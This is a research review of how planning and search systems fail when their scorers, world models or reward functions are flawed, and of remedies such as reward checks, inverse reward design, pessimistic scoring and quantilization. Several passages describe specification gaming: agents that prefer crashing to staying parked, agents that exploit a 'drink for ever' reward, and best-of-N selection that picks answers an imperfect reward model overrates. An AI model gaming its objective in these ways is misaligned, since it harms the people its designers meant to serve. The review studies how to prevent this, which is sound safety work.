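The losses were generally larger on harder problems, where search is most needed. They were larger still when the scorer had not trained on problems of the same difficulty. On level 5, the outcome scorer's deficit rose from 23.9 points to 32.8.

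Keeping more partial solutions helped the search solve more problems, but the number solved rose more slowly than it did with more independent attempts. Generating more candidates while keeping the same number of partial solutions did not help, and sometimes lowered the number of problems solved.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues took partial solutions from the search and completed each one several times to see whether it could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the outcome scorer's failures, the system had generated promising partial solutions at some step but discarded them all because the scorer ranked them too low. Generating more candidates makes a good one more likely, but it also gives the scorer more chances to overrate a bad one. Independent attempts avoid this problem because none of them are discarded halfway.

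Yu and colleagues tried relying less on the scorer by choosing partial solutions at random, with better odds for those with higher scores. This raised by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points the share of steps at which at least one good partial solution survived. They didn't report how many more problems this solved.

The comparison is most relevant where a proof checker, a set of software tests or another reliable method can pick the right answer out of 32. Without one, the system still has to choose among its independent solutions, perhaps with the same faulty scorer. The models were also small by current standards, and the researchers didn't test whether larger scorers or more training data would remove the problem. Wei and colleagues likewise conclude that tree search works best when a system can check final answers reliably. They report typical gains of 10% to 40% in mathematics and programming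 over a single answer from the model.

### Backing out of a mistake

Small errors in a scorer can also do damage. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a system writes a string of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and should produce only strings without a *c*, each equally often. It writes one letter at a time, choosing each with probability proportional to its score. The scores are correct except that partial strings ending in *a* score, say, 10% too high. The system then writes *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4%, instead of 50%.

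The scorer's error adds about 2 extra a's to a string of 100 letters, which the normal variation of about 5 hides. The same error adds about 238 to a string of 10,000, where the normal variation is about 50, so almost every string the system writes at that length has too many a's.

Their remedy, called VGB, lets the system delete as well as write. At each step it does nothing with probability one half. Otherwise it chooses between adding a token (a word or part of a word) and deleting the last one. It weights each possible addition by the language model's probability for that token times the score of the resulting text, and it weights deletion by the score of the current text.

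If the scorer overrates a partial text by 10%, VGB puts 10% more weight on entering it and 10% more on backing out of it, and over a long run the two cancel. The frequency of each finished text then depends only on the language model and the final score. Errors in the partial scores affect how long the process takes.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove this assuming that the final scores are exact and that every partial score is within a factor F of its true value. For a text of H tokens, the number of steps needed to get arbitrarily close to the right frequencies then grows roughly as H²F⁴. A run may stop at an unfinished text, and repeating it until it finishes raises the total to about H³, though a refinement brings this back to H². For a text of 1,000 tokens, H² is a million, while ordinary writing takes 1,000 steps.

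The assumption about partial scores is demanding. If a scorer underrates some promising partial solution tenfold, F is 10 and the guarantee allows for 10,000 times as many steps. The outright rejections that Yu and colleagues observed could be even worse. A limit on the absolute error, like Singh and Yee's e, isn't enough for any efficient method. In the letter example, a random string of 100 letters has about a 2 in 10¹⁸ chance of containing no c, so an error of 0.01 in the starting score would be far larger than the true value.

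A second theorem doesn't require exact final scores and requires the partial scores to be accurate only on average, but its guarantee is much weaker. When H is 100 and F is 1.1, it guarantees that 90% of what the system should write gets at least about 1/58,000 of its proper probability.

In tests on the example above, VGB matched the intended frequencies better than letter-by-letter writing did, and its advantage grew with length. It also balanced accuracy and variety well when a small model completed sequences of brackets. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB's mix of lengths was closer to the target, with an error of 70 against 92, but its mix of data types was no better. Most of these gains took extra computing time. The tests measured whether the system wrote texts in the right proportions and didn't include long mathematical solutions,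 so it is unclear whether VGB would fix the failures in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

### Prediction errors that change the decision

An agent's prediction errors also matter only if they affect its choices. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested this in a small grid where an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that described each situation, six affected the task, such as the agent's position and whether it was carrying the key, and six did not, such as the position of a drifting object.

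The researchers added random errors to a perfect model of the grid and let the agent plan four steps ahead. With errors only in the irrelevant numbers, it succeeded 97% of the time, the same as with the perfect model. When the total error was almost the same but mainly in the relevant numbers, it succeeded 37% of the time. Across 48 such models, the error in the relevant numbers predicted success almost perfectly (a rank correlation of −0.98), while total error predicted it weakly (−0.32).

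Small errors in relevant numbers usually did no harm either, because the planner rounded positions to the nearest square, which usually removed errors of less than half a square. Rounding helped less in deeper planning, because errors built up with each predicted step until positions rounded to the wrong square. Errors in irrelevant numbers were harmless at every depth.

The payoffs determine which model errors matter. In a second task, a previously irrelevant colour showed which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard worth −1. An agent whose model made errors about the colour succeeded 97% of the time in the original task but only 82% in the second, where it sometimes walked into the hazard. A designer who adds a penalty for a new kind of harm may therefore need a model that predicts things that did not matter before.

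The strong correlations come from errors that the researchers deliberately added, in a planner built to ignore the irrelevant numbers. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven models that learned the grid from data. One of these models learned to predict only the relevant numbers. It had the lowest relevant error of the seven but succeeded 4% of the time, because its predictions drifted into situations unlike its training data.

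Another model learned from 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but when the agent picked up the key, the model predicted a value of 0.19 for carrying it. The true value was 1, and the door needed at least 0.5 to open. Every plan that went through the door therefore appeared to fail, and the agent never reached the goal. Giving extra weight in training to key pickups and door openings produced the best learned model, with 79% success against 75% for equal weighting, although that difference is within the margin of error.

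## Checking a payoff function before relying on it

The agent in the key-and-door grid failed because its model was wrong, but a planner with a perfect model will also fail if its payoffs are wrong. Payoffs are easier to check, because a designer can score a few outcomes by hand before any agent acts on them. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, which they wrote for training rewards but which work equally well for a planner's payoffs. Four of them can show that the numbers are wrong:

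- Two outcomes score in the wrong order, although everyone agrees which is better.
- The numbers make an agent accept risks that the people affected would refuse.
- An agent can raise its score by behaving worse.
- The numbers reward a way of doing the task, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, with no guarantee that this leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

The other four are warning signs. An outcome that matters may be missing, the same outcome may count twice, the designer may have tuned the numbers by trial and error, or the written description may be incomplete. Of ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully stated the reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end a run and the length of a time step. Such details can change the best plan, as in the earlier examples of the corridor with a pit and the robot pushing against a wall.

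### A pair of outcomes that nobody disputes

The quickest test is to take two outcomes, one obviously better than the other, and check that the payoff function scores the better one higher. Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. In Knox's simple case, each stretch of progress adds 1 and a crash subtracts 1. A car that covers four stretches and then crashes scores 3, while the parked car scores 0, so an agent with this reward would choose the crash.

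Published rewards had the same fault. One from 2019 awarded up to 1 point per step for speed and deducted 10 for a collision, so eleven steps at 80 km/h outweighed the penalty for a crash. Another, from 2020, deducted 50 for a collision and 50 for running out of time, so a parked car that ran out of time lost as much as one that crashed.

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. Nine of the ten gave enough detail for the comparison, and in seven of those, the reward function scored the crash above staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The nine reward functions date from 2017 to 2020, so they are evidence of how researchers designed rewards then, but little evidence about the cars on the road now.

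The calculation leaves out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Discounting would usually make the crash count for even less, because the crash comes after the progress that earned the car points.

### Varying the odds

Two of the nine rewards ranked the crash below staying parked. One of them, for crossing junctions, gave +1 for a successful crossing and −10 for a collision, and subtracted 0.01 per step. Ignoring the small step penalty, driving scores the same as staying parked when the car crashes once for every ten successful crossings. The reward ranks the outcomes correctly, but few people would ride in a car that crashed that often.

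A designer can find such faults by comparing the indifference point that the payoffs imply with the risk people would accept. Knox and colleagues converted each reward's indifference point into kilometres per crash and compared it with police-reported crash rates for American drivers. They also estimated a rate for drunk drivers aged 16 to 17 by multiplying the sober rate for that age group by 37. American law allows sober 16-year-olds to drive and forbids drunk driving, so the sober and drunk rates for this age group give a very rough idea of what risk society tolerates.

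All nine rewards gave driving a higher score than staying parked, even for a car that crashed as often as the drunk teenager. The strictest still did so for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often.

The same test works outside driving. In a video game, the sure outcome might be finishing the level immediately, and the gamble might be staying to collect more points at the risk of running out of time.

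### The objection that strict penalties stop learning

Designers sometimes choose a mild crash penalty when training an agent, because a realistic one can teach a beginner to stay parked. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but argue that a mild penalty is the wrong remedy. A crash does the same harm however skilled the driver is, so a penalty set low to suit a beginner is too mild once the car improves.

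They suggest two alternatives. The designer can start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Or the designer can decide on the true penalty first, train with a much smaller one, and raise it in stages to the true value, so that the final stage uses the reward the designer actually wants. If the penalty rises faster than the driving improves, though, the car could go back to staying parked.

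### Loopholes in recorded behaviour

Some faults appear only when an agent acts. If the agent does something undesirable, the designer can edit a recording of the run just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then score both versions with the payoff function. If the original scores higher, the payoff function probably encourages the behaviour.

Suppose a car passes close to an erratic driver without changing lanes. In the edited version of this run, the car moves over one lane first, and everything else stays the same. The 2019 reward subtracted 0.25 for a lane change, so the safer run scores 0.25 less.

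Thirteen of the 19 driving papers rewarded some way of driving as well as its results, and two more arguably did. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the thirteen closely, and none of those eight separated these hints about how to drive from the true objective. In one, the researchers reported that their car took poor lines around the track partly because the reward held it to the centre.

A payoff term that sometimes works against safety isn't always a fault. A penalty for fuel use discourages acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. But fuel costs money, and if the penalty is weighted correctly, avoiding the collision will far outweigh it. A reward for staying in lane is more of a problem, because staying in lane has no value of its own and an agent can collect the reward while the drive as a whole gets worse.

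### Measuring agreement with a person's ranking

With many outcomes to compare, a designer can summarise the pair test in one number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call theirs the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of runs, and the designer ranks the same runs by their returns. The coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

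P counts the pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, and Q counts the pairs that appear in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that tie only in the ranking by return, and Y counts the pairs that tie only in the person's ranking. A coefficient of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means one ranking reverses the other.

The items can include gambles. The table uses Knox's driving payoffs from earlier.

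| Outcome | Payoff | Rank by payoff | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of success, 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four items make six pairs. Five are in the same order and one is reversed, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Neither does potential-based shaping, as long as the runs in each pair have the same starting conditions. This is useful because neither change alters what the agent should do.

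Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners and the grid game Hungry-Thirsty. The agent finds food in one corner and water in another, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it tries to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. The practitioners saw a ranking of 12 runs and repeatedly chose between two rewards. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time with only the rewards to go on, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. They also found the choice less demanding with the coefficient, rating the workload about 2 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 3.2 without it.

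In a later study with a harder task, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. An expert had compared pairs of video clips, and all 11 could see the returns their weights gave to 15 of those pairs. Six of them also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient after every change. Agents trained on those six people's final weights landed on the target in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five people's weights.

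That difference is large but uncertain, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points. One perfect set of weights and four complete failures would give the same result as the five people without the coefficient got. The coefficient also saved little work, since people with it adjusted their weights 44 times on average and people without it 50 times.

### When a ranking can reveal wrong severity

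The practitioners in both studies worked from comparisons of past runs, which included no gambles. Such a test can miss a penalty that is the wrong size. In the driving table, the three outcomes other than the gamble give a coefficient of 1, even though a crash penalty of 50 is far too small.

With the gamble included, the coefficient reaches 1 only if the crash scores below −90, because 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. Penalties of 91 and 91 million both meet this condition, so they give the same coefficient. A gamble that the person would accept sets an upper limit on the penalty. If they would drive with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash, the penalty must be below about a million.

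A gamble exposes a wrong payoff only if its odds lie between the person's indifference point and the one that the payoffs imply. With the crash at −50, driving has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of a crash is below 1 in 6. A 1 in 4 chance would reveal nothing, because the person would refuse to drive and driving would also have the lower expected payoff. A 1 in a billion chance would probably reveal nothing either, because the person would drive and driving would have the higher expected payoff. The designer therefore needs several gambles with odds spread over the range where mistakes are likely.

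Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even error-free comparisons of guaranteed outcomes can fail to determine the sizes of rewards. In an environment with chance events, those comparisons may not be enough to find the best policy. They also prove that a complete set of comparisons between gambles determines the reward, except for changes that don't affect the agent's preferences, such as doubling every reward.

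Comparisons between guaranteed outcomes can still reveal something about severity when harms add up within a run. If a person would rather have one broken mirror than three scraped bumpers, the penalty for the mirror should be less than three times the penalty for a scrape. Skalse and colleagues show that in some environments, comparisons of this kind determine everything about the reward except its scale. But few people can imagine a run with 100,000 minor scrapes to compare with one death.

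How often people make mistakes can also show how much better one outcome is than another. A common model assumes that people choose the worse outcome more often when the two are close in value. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons do reveal the size of the gap if the data is unlimited and the mistakes follow this model exactly.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that this works in practice. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important. Real data sets also usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so they give no rate of mistakes.

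A training method that sees only which of two answers people prefer provably cannot always find the language model they would like best. For example, one model might correct a dangerous medical error, a correction worth 100, while another makes two improvements in style worth 0.2 each. Counting preferred answers favours the second model by two to one.

Their remedy is to ask how much money each improvement would be worth. Five people gave more than 25,000 such answers, and each answer took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. This shows the amounts aren't just noise, though training on such answers gives a model an advantage in predicting more of them. Nobody paid any money, and the method assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same.

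Training a reward to maximise the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient doesn't determine how severely it should penalise bad outcomes either. The 2026 Lunar Lander paper introduces Soft-TAC, which replaces the count of matching pairs with a smooth function of the gap between the two returns in each pair, so that a program can adjust the reward gradually. As the function becomes sharper, the scores of all rewards that order every pair correctly converge. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues used Soft-TAC and a standard method to learn a timid driving style from the same kind of comparisons. Soft-TAC set the collision penalty at 2.4 and the standard method set it at 0.8, so the penalty depended on the method as well as the comparisons.

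### Tuning by trial and error

Many designers skip these tests. They train an agent, watch what it does, change the reward and try again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 22 had designed their latest reward this way.

A designer risks tuning the reward to one training method. Booth and colleagues tested this in Hungry-Thirsty with 5,196 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents with each function and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (rank correlation 0.07).

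Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. In a smaller test with 107 rewards, the correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Under one of these rewards, agents spent about 232,000 steps without hunger over all of training with one algorithm, but only 107 steps with another.

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same game. The right policy scored highest under 83% of the experts' rewards when food and water were close together, but under only 47% when they were as far apart as possible. Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better under at least one of three standard algorithms. Counting all 15 as cases of overfitting uses a broad definition, since the final reward only had to do worse under one algorithm.

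The main cause of invalid rewards was that experts scored how good each situation seemed and forgot that the agent adds up the scores. One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward was to drink for ever, because an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at almost every step, while a trip to distant food risks many steps at −1.

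Using the game's own objective as the reward would have avoided the problem, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the experts added hints. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping two rewards, one that defines the task and another that helps the algorithm learn. Knox and colleagues add that designers should change the task's reward after watching an agent only if what they saw changed their view of what the task should be.

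People without training may not be at a special disadvantage in writing rewards. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) found that non-experts could write and interpret rewards about as well as goals, although they strongly preferred goals. The tasks had no chance events, so participants did not have to decide how much risk a reward should allow.

### Telling a scoring fault from a search fault

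Trial and error can also lead a planner's designer to change the wrong part. If a car takes a dangerous route because its search didn't include the safe one, a larger crash penalty may hide the problem on that road and make the car too cautious elsewhere.

A designer who knows a good plan can have the planner score it to find out whether the search or the scoring failed. If the plan scores better than every plan the search considered, the search missed it. If it scores worse than the plan the agent chose, the scoring is wrong. The designer can then check the payoff function itself by carrying out both plans and applying it to the actual results.

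| Planner's score for the good plan | Payoff for the real outcomes | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Better than every plan it considered | Not needed | Search |
| Worse than the plan it chose | Good plan does better | Predictions |
| Worse than the plan it chose | Good plan still does worse | Payoff |

Where chance matters, the comparison needs many runs, and a rare disaster may not occur in any of them.

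*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on planners for simulated robots. Each planner has a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's camera will see after a series of actions. The planner tries thousands of action sequences, concentrating on promising ones. It scores each sequence by the distance between the predicted result and a goal image, so lower scores are better.

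In PushT, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. Jia and colleagues took the tasks from recorded demonstrations, so they had a working solution for each. The planner failed 20 of 64 tasks. In 17 of those failures, the known solution had a lower cost than all 900 of the planner's recorded candidates. They also carried out all 900 candidates for each task. Choosing better among them could have prevented at most three of the failures.

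Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, gave the opposite result. With the same type of world model, the planner failed 67 of 112 tasks, and in every failure at least one candidate had a cost no higher than the known solution's. Jia and colleagues measured the cost's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure. It was 0.94 on real outcomes, so the cost itself was sound, but only 0.54 on the model's predictions, close to the 0.5 of a coin toss.

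The optimizer's curse explains the failures. The known solutions had a real cost of 0, but the model predicted 0.58 for them and only 0.32 for the plans the search picked. In one task, the model predicted that the chosen plan would open a door, but it stayed half open.

Different remedies worked in the two environments. On 96 new PushT tasks, adding action sequences from similar demonstrations to the candidates raised the number solved from 62 to 78, and the planner still solved every task it had solved before. Starting the search from those sequences, known as a warm start, solved 80, while a search four times larger solved 70.

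In Metaworld, adding demonstrations to the candidates changed almost nothing, because the planner nearly always gave its own overrated plans a lower predicted cost. The larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of the 112 tasks but solved 43, compared with 45 before. Averaging the actions from the 30 most similar demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose one of the 30 solved at most 87.

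Most of averaging's lead over the warm start came from placing the robot's hand correctly. Without information about where the hand should end up, averaging solved only 13 of the 168 tasks. When the agent had to pass through a door in a wall, averaging solved 3 of 64 tasks and the warm start solved 59, because the demonstrations went through the door at different times.

The fault also depends on the model. Jia and colleagues kept the PushT tasks and the search the same but stored the model's numbers less precisely. On another 96 tasks, the warm start solved 86 with the full model and 6 with a 4-bit version, while averaging, which doesn't use the model, solved 53 either way. Most failures had become scoring failures. A designer who changes the world model should therefore repeat the test.

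Jia and colleagues point out that comparing success rates would have picked the same remedies, so the test mainly explains why a remedy works. The test also requires tasks that can be solved within the planner's lookahead. Metaworld's official goals are too far away for any single plan to reach, and on those tasks, even an expert's opening moves never score better than the planner's own candidates.

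## Planning when the payoff may be wrong

Checks on a payoff function reveal faults only in the outcomes and gambles someone thinks to test, so a designer can also assume some faults remain and build the planner to cope with them. The planner can infer what the designer probably wanted, penalize plans with doubtful scores, or limit how hard it pursues a high score. It can do any of these at decision time, without retraining.

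### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that must cross dirt and grass to reach a target. The robot later meets lava, which the engineer never considered. If the reward puts no penalty on lava, a robot that takes the reward literally will drive straight through the lava.

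Their method treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. The robot has to know which environment the engineer had in mind, which they call the training environment. It then works through four steps:

1. It considers many candidates for the true reward, including some that penalise things absent from the training environment.
2. It works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward.
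3. It scores that behaviour with each candidate. A candidate gains weight if the behaviour scores well compared with what other written rewards would have produced.
4. In a new environment, it picks a plan that does well even under the least favourable of the plausible candidates.

The third step needs a model of how engineers make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that an engineer writes a particular reward with probability proportional to e^(βV), where V is the true value of the behaviour that reward produces in the training environment. A larger β means a more skilled engineer.

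Suppose the engineer wrote "avoid grass" but could have written "ignore grass". If grass is bad, "avoid grass" leads to behaviour worth 5 and "ignore grass" to behaviour worth 2. With β at 1, the engineer would then write "avoid grass" with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e²), or 95%. If grass is harmless, "avoid grass" leads to a detour worth 5 and "ignore grass" to a direct route worth 6, so the probability of writing "avoid grass" is 27%. A robot that started with even odds should now put the probability that grass is bad at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.27), or about 78%.

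The same calculation leaves the robot just as unsure about lava as it was at the start. The training environment contains no lava, so a candidate that penalises it and one that rewards it give the behaviour the same score.

### Crossing the lava

Suppose that in the new environment a short route crosses two squares of dirt and three of lava, and a long route crosses eight squares of dirt. Reaching the target adds 10, each dirt square subtracts 1, and the written reward gives lava 0. Taken literally, this reward gives the short route 8 and the long one 2.

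Now suppose the robot thinks each lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The short route scores 10 − 2 − 30 = −22 at worst, while the long route always scores 2, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the long route. A robot that averages the possible values treats lava as worth 0 and drives through it, just as it would under the written reward. Inferring the uncertainty therefore protects the robot only if the planner is also cautious about it.

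Caution leads to a worse result when the surprise is a good one. If the unknown squares held gold worth 10 each, the cautious robot would still take the long route, worth 2, instead of the short one, worth 38. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose two plans score 10 and 6 under candidate X, and 3 and 4 under candidate Y. The worst cases are 3 and 4, so the robot takes the second plan. Adding 100 to both scores under Y still leaves the second plan higher under Y, but the worst cases become 10 and 6, so the robot switches to the first plan. Such shifts don't change the choice of an agent that maximises an average.

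The candidate payoffs therefore need a common zero point. One option is to give the robot's starting state the same value under every candidate. The robot then tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Another option is to compare each plan with the behaviour expected in the training environment. The second option worked best in preliminary tests, probably because the new maps resembled the old ones.

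### Experiments with inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps and counted how often the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass and had no lava, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. In the simplest version, where the robot could recognise lava as a separate kind of terrain, the cautious planner reliably avoided it.

In another version, two sensors both identified terrain correctly on the training maps, but on the test maps lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The written reward relied on one sensor, but a reward relying on the other would have worked equally well in training. The cautious planner therefore headed for squares that both sensors identified as the target.

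In the hardest versions, the robot had no category for lava and received each square as a list of 50 numbers. The cautious planner still avoided lava when the reward applied directly to those numbers. Every method did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labelled it "target".

The researchers drew the rewards in these tests at random or fixed them in advance, rather than having people write them, so the tests don't show whether real designers err in the way the model assumes. The method fails if no candidate comes close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, notes that the candidates for the true reward can differ from the rewards a designer could write. That helps when the designer has no way to refer to lava in the reward, but someone still has to choose the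 candidates.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, a later study by Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), had human participants write a separate reward for each environment and used the same kind of inference to combine the rewards. In one task, 30 people set rewards for five grid maps, and in another, people set rewards for a robot arm working near a person and fragile objects. The method took 51% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments. In environments the participants hadn't seen, the resulting plans also had 70% less regret (the true reward lost compared with the best possible plan).

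The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. When every environment contained every feature, the two approaches performed about equally. In the grid task, participants saw the path the true reward produced and tried to reproduce it, which is easier than working out what they wanted. Ratner and colleagues also planned with the average of the candidates, so their results support the inference but provide little evidence about caution.

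### Marking down doubtful scores

Pessimistic planning can work without a list of candidate rewards. It gives each plan the score

estimate − λ × uncertainty,

and picks the highest. The designer chooses λ, usually so that the result is a likely lower limit on the plan's true payoff. CVaR, by contrast, makes a planner cautious about bad luck. This penalty makes it cautious about errors in its own scores.

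Take ten plans that people have used before for some task, each equally often.

| Plan | Estimated payoff | Uncertainty | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 to 9 | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 1 each | Same as estimated |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

An ordinary planner picks plan 1 and gets 0. With λ at 3, plan 1 scores 5, plan 2 scores 3 and plan 3 scores 8, so a pessimistic planner picks plan 3 and gets 11. It makes the same choice for any λ between 2.25 and 7. It picks plan 1 if λ is lower, and plan 10, the most familiar and least rewarding plan, if λ is higher. It never picks plan 2, the best one, because that plan is too unusual for its score.

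The method depends on identifying which scores are doubtful. If the planner gave plan 1 an uncertainty of 1, the same as most of the other plans, it would keep choosing plan 1 until λ passed 16, then switch to plan 10. It would not choose plan 3 at any value of λ.

### A test on language models

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested pessimism on a simple kind of search in which a language model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. As in step-by-step search with a scorer, generating more candidates produces more that the reward model overrates.

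A second network, trained to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, provides the measure of uncertainty. It predicts poorly on unusual answers, so the size of its error serves as the penalty. It was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Questions | Score only, best N | Score only, N = 512 | Score and penalty, N = 512 | Penalty only, N = 512 |
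|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised accuracy above the best that the score alone achieved at any N. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty, since a moderate penalty still gives a badly misleading score too much influence.

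Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer near the top of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also lacked a required final line that was common in the predictor's training data. A planner that mainly needs to avoid an unfamiliar disaster may not have a formatting clue like this.

Larger predictors had about half the error of small ones, but using them for the penalty led to slightly lower accuracy on GSM8K, apparently because they also predicted the reward model's activity well on unusual answers. Yu, Wu and Block also criticise an earlier method that keeps the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the model's usual ones. This method stopped accuracy from falling as N grew, but it struggled to beat ordinary selection with a well-chosen N.

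### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts with a trusted set of plans, such as plans people have used. It ranks them by payoff and picks one at random from the top fraction q. When q is 1, it imitates the trusted set, and as q shrinks towards 0, it approaches ordinary maximisation within that set.

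*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very probably safe, but someone who searches for an extreme apple may end up with the rotten one.

The guarantee follows from how much the quantilizer can change each plan's probability. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the trusted set. Let c(a) be its hidden harm, meaning the amount by which its true payoff falls short of its score, and suppose this is never negative. The quantilizer discards the plans outside the top fraction q and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by 1/q to make them add up to 1. No plan's new probability Q(a) can therefore exceed D(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

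expected harm = ΣQ(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × ΣD(a)c(a).

The last sum is the average harm in the trusted set, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that average. If one trusted plan in a million causes a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking such a plan in each decision.

In the list of ten plans, only plan 1 has hidden harm. Its score is 20 too high, so the average harm is 2.

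| q | Average estimate | Expected hidden harm | Average true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 2 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 4 | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Picking from the top half beats both imitation and maximisation. Its result is lower than the pessimistic planner's 11, but it doesn't require knowing which score is doubtful. If plan 1 were truly worth −50, imitation would average 2.2 and the top half −1.6, and no smaller q would beat imitation. The method also can't choose a plan outside the trusted set, however good that plan is.

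### What the guarantee assumes

According to *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), quantilization has the best guarantee available if hidden harm can be arbitrarily large but plans have no hidden benefits. A strategy that makes some plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted set could cause more harm, because all the harm might come from that plan.

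Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. Suppose half the trusted plans are worth 100 more than their scores and the other half are worth 100 less. The average hidden harm is 0, but if the harmful half has the higher scores, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 always picks a harmful plan. Where both hidden harms and hidden benefits are unlimited, Carey proves that only imitation has a guarantee. If hidden harm has a known limit, either imitation or maximisation has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

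The essay *when to use quantilization* adds three practical conditions for using the method. Doing somewhat better than people already do has to be enough for the task. Anything important that the payoff leaves out has to be reflected in the trusted plans. Higher-scoring plans also have to be enough of an improvement to justify the added risk. An example from a discussion of the essay is hiring a teacher at random from those whose pupils get the best test results. This works if few teachers teach to the test, but if they all do, the trusted set is already full of the behaviour the method should avoid.

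*Embedded Agency* points out that designers have no obvious way to get trusted plans or to estimate their average harm. Lowering q may seem to improve results until the agent suddenly fails. An agent that improves itself or builds other agents also has no particular reason to keep quantilizing.

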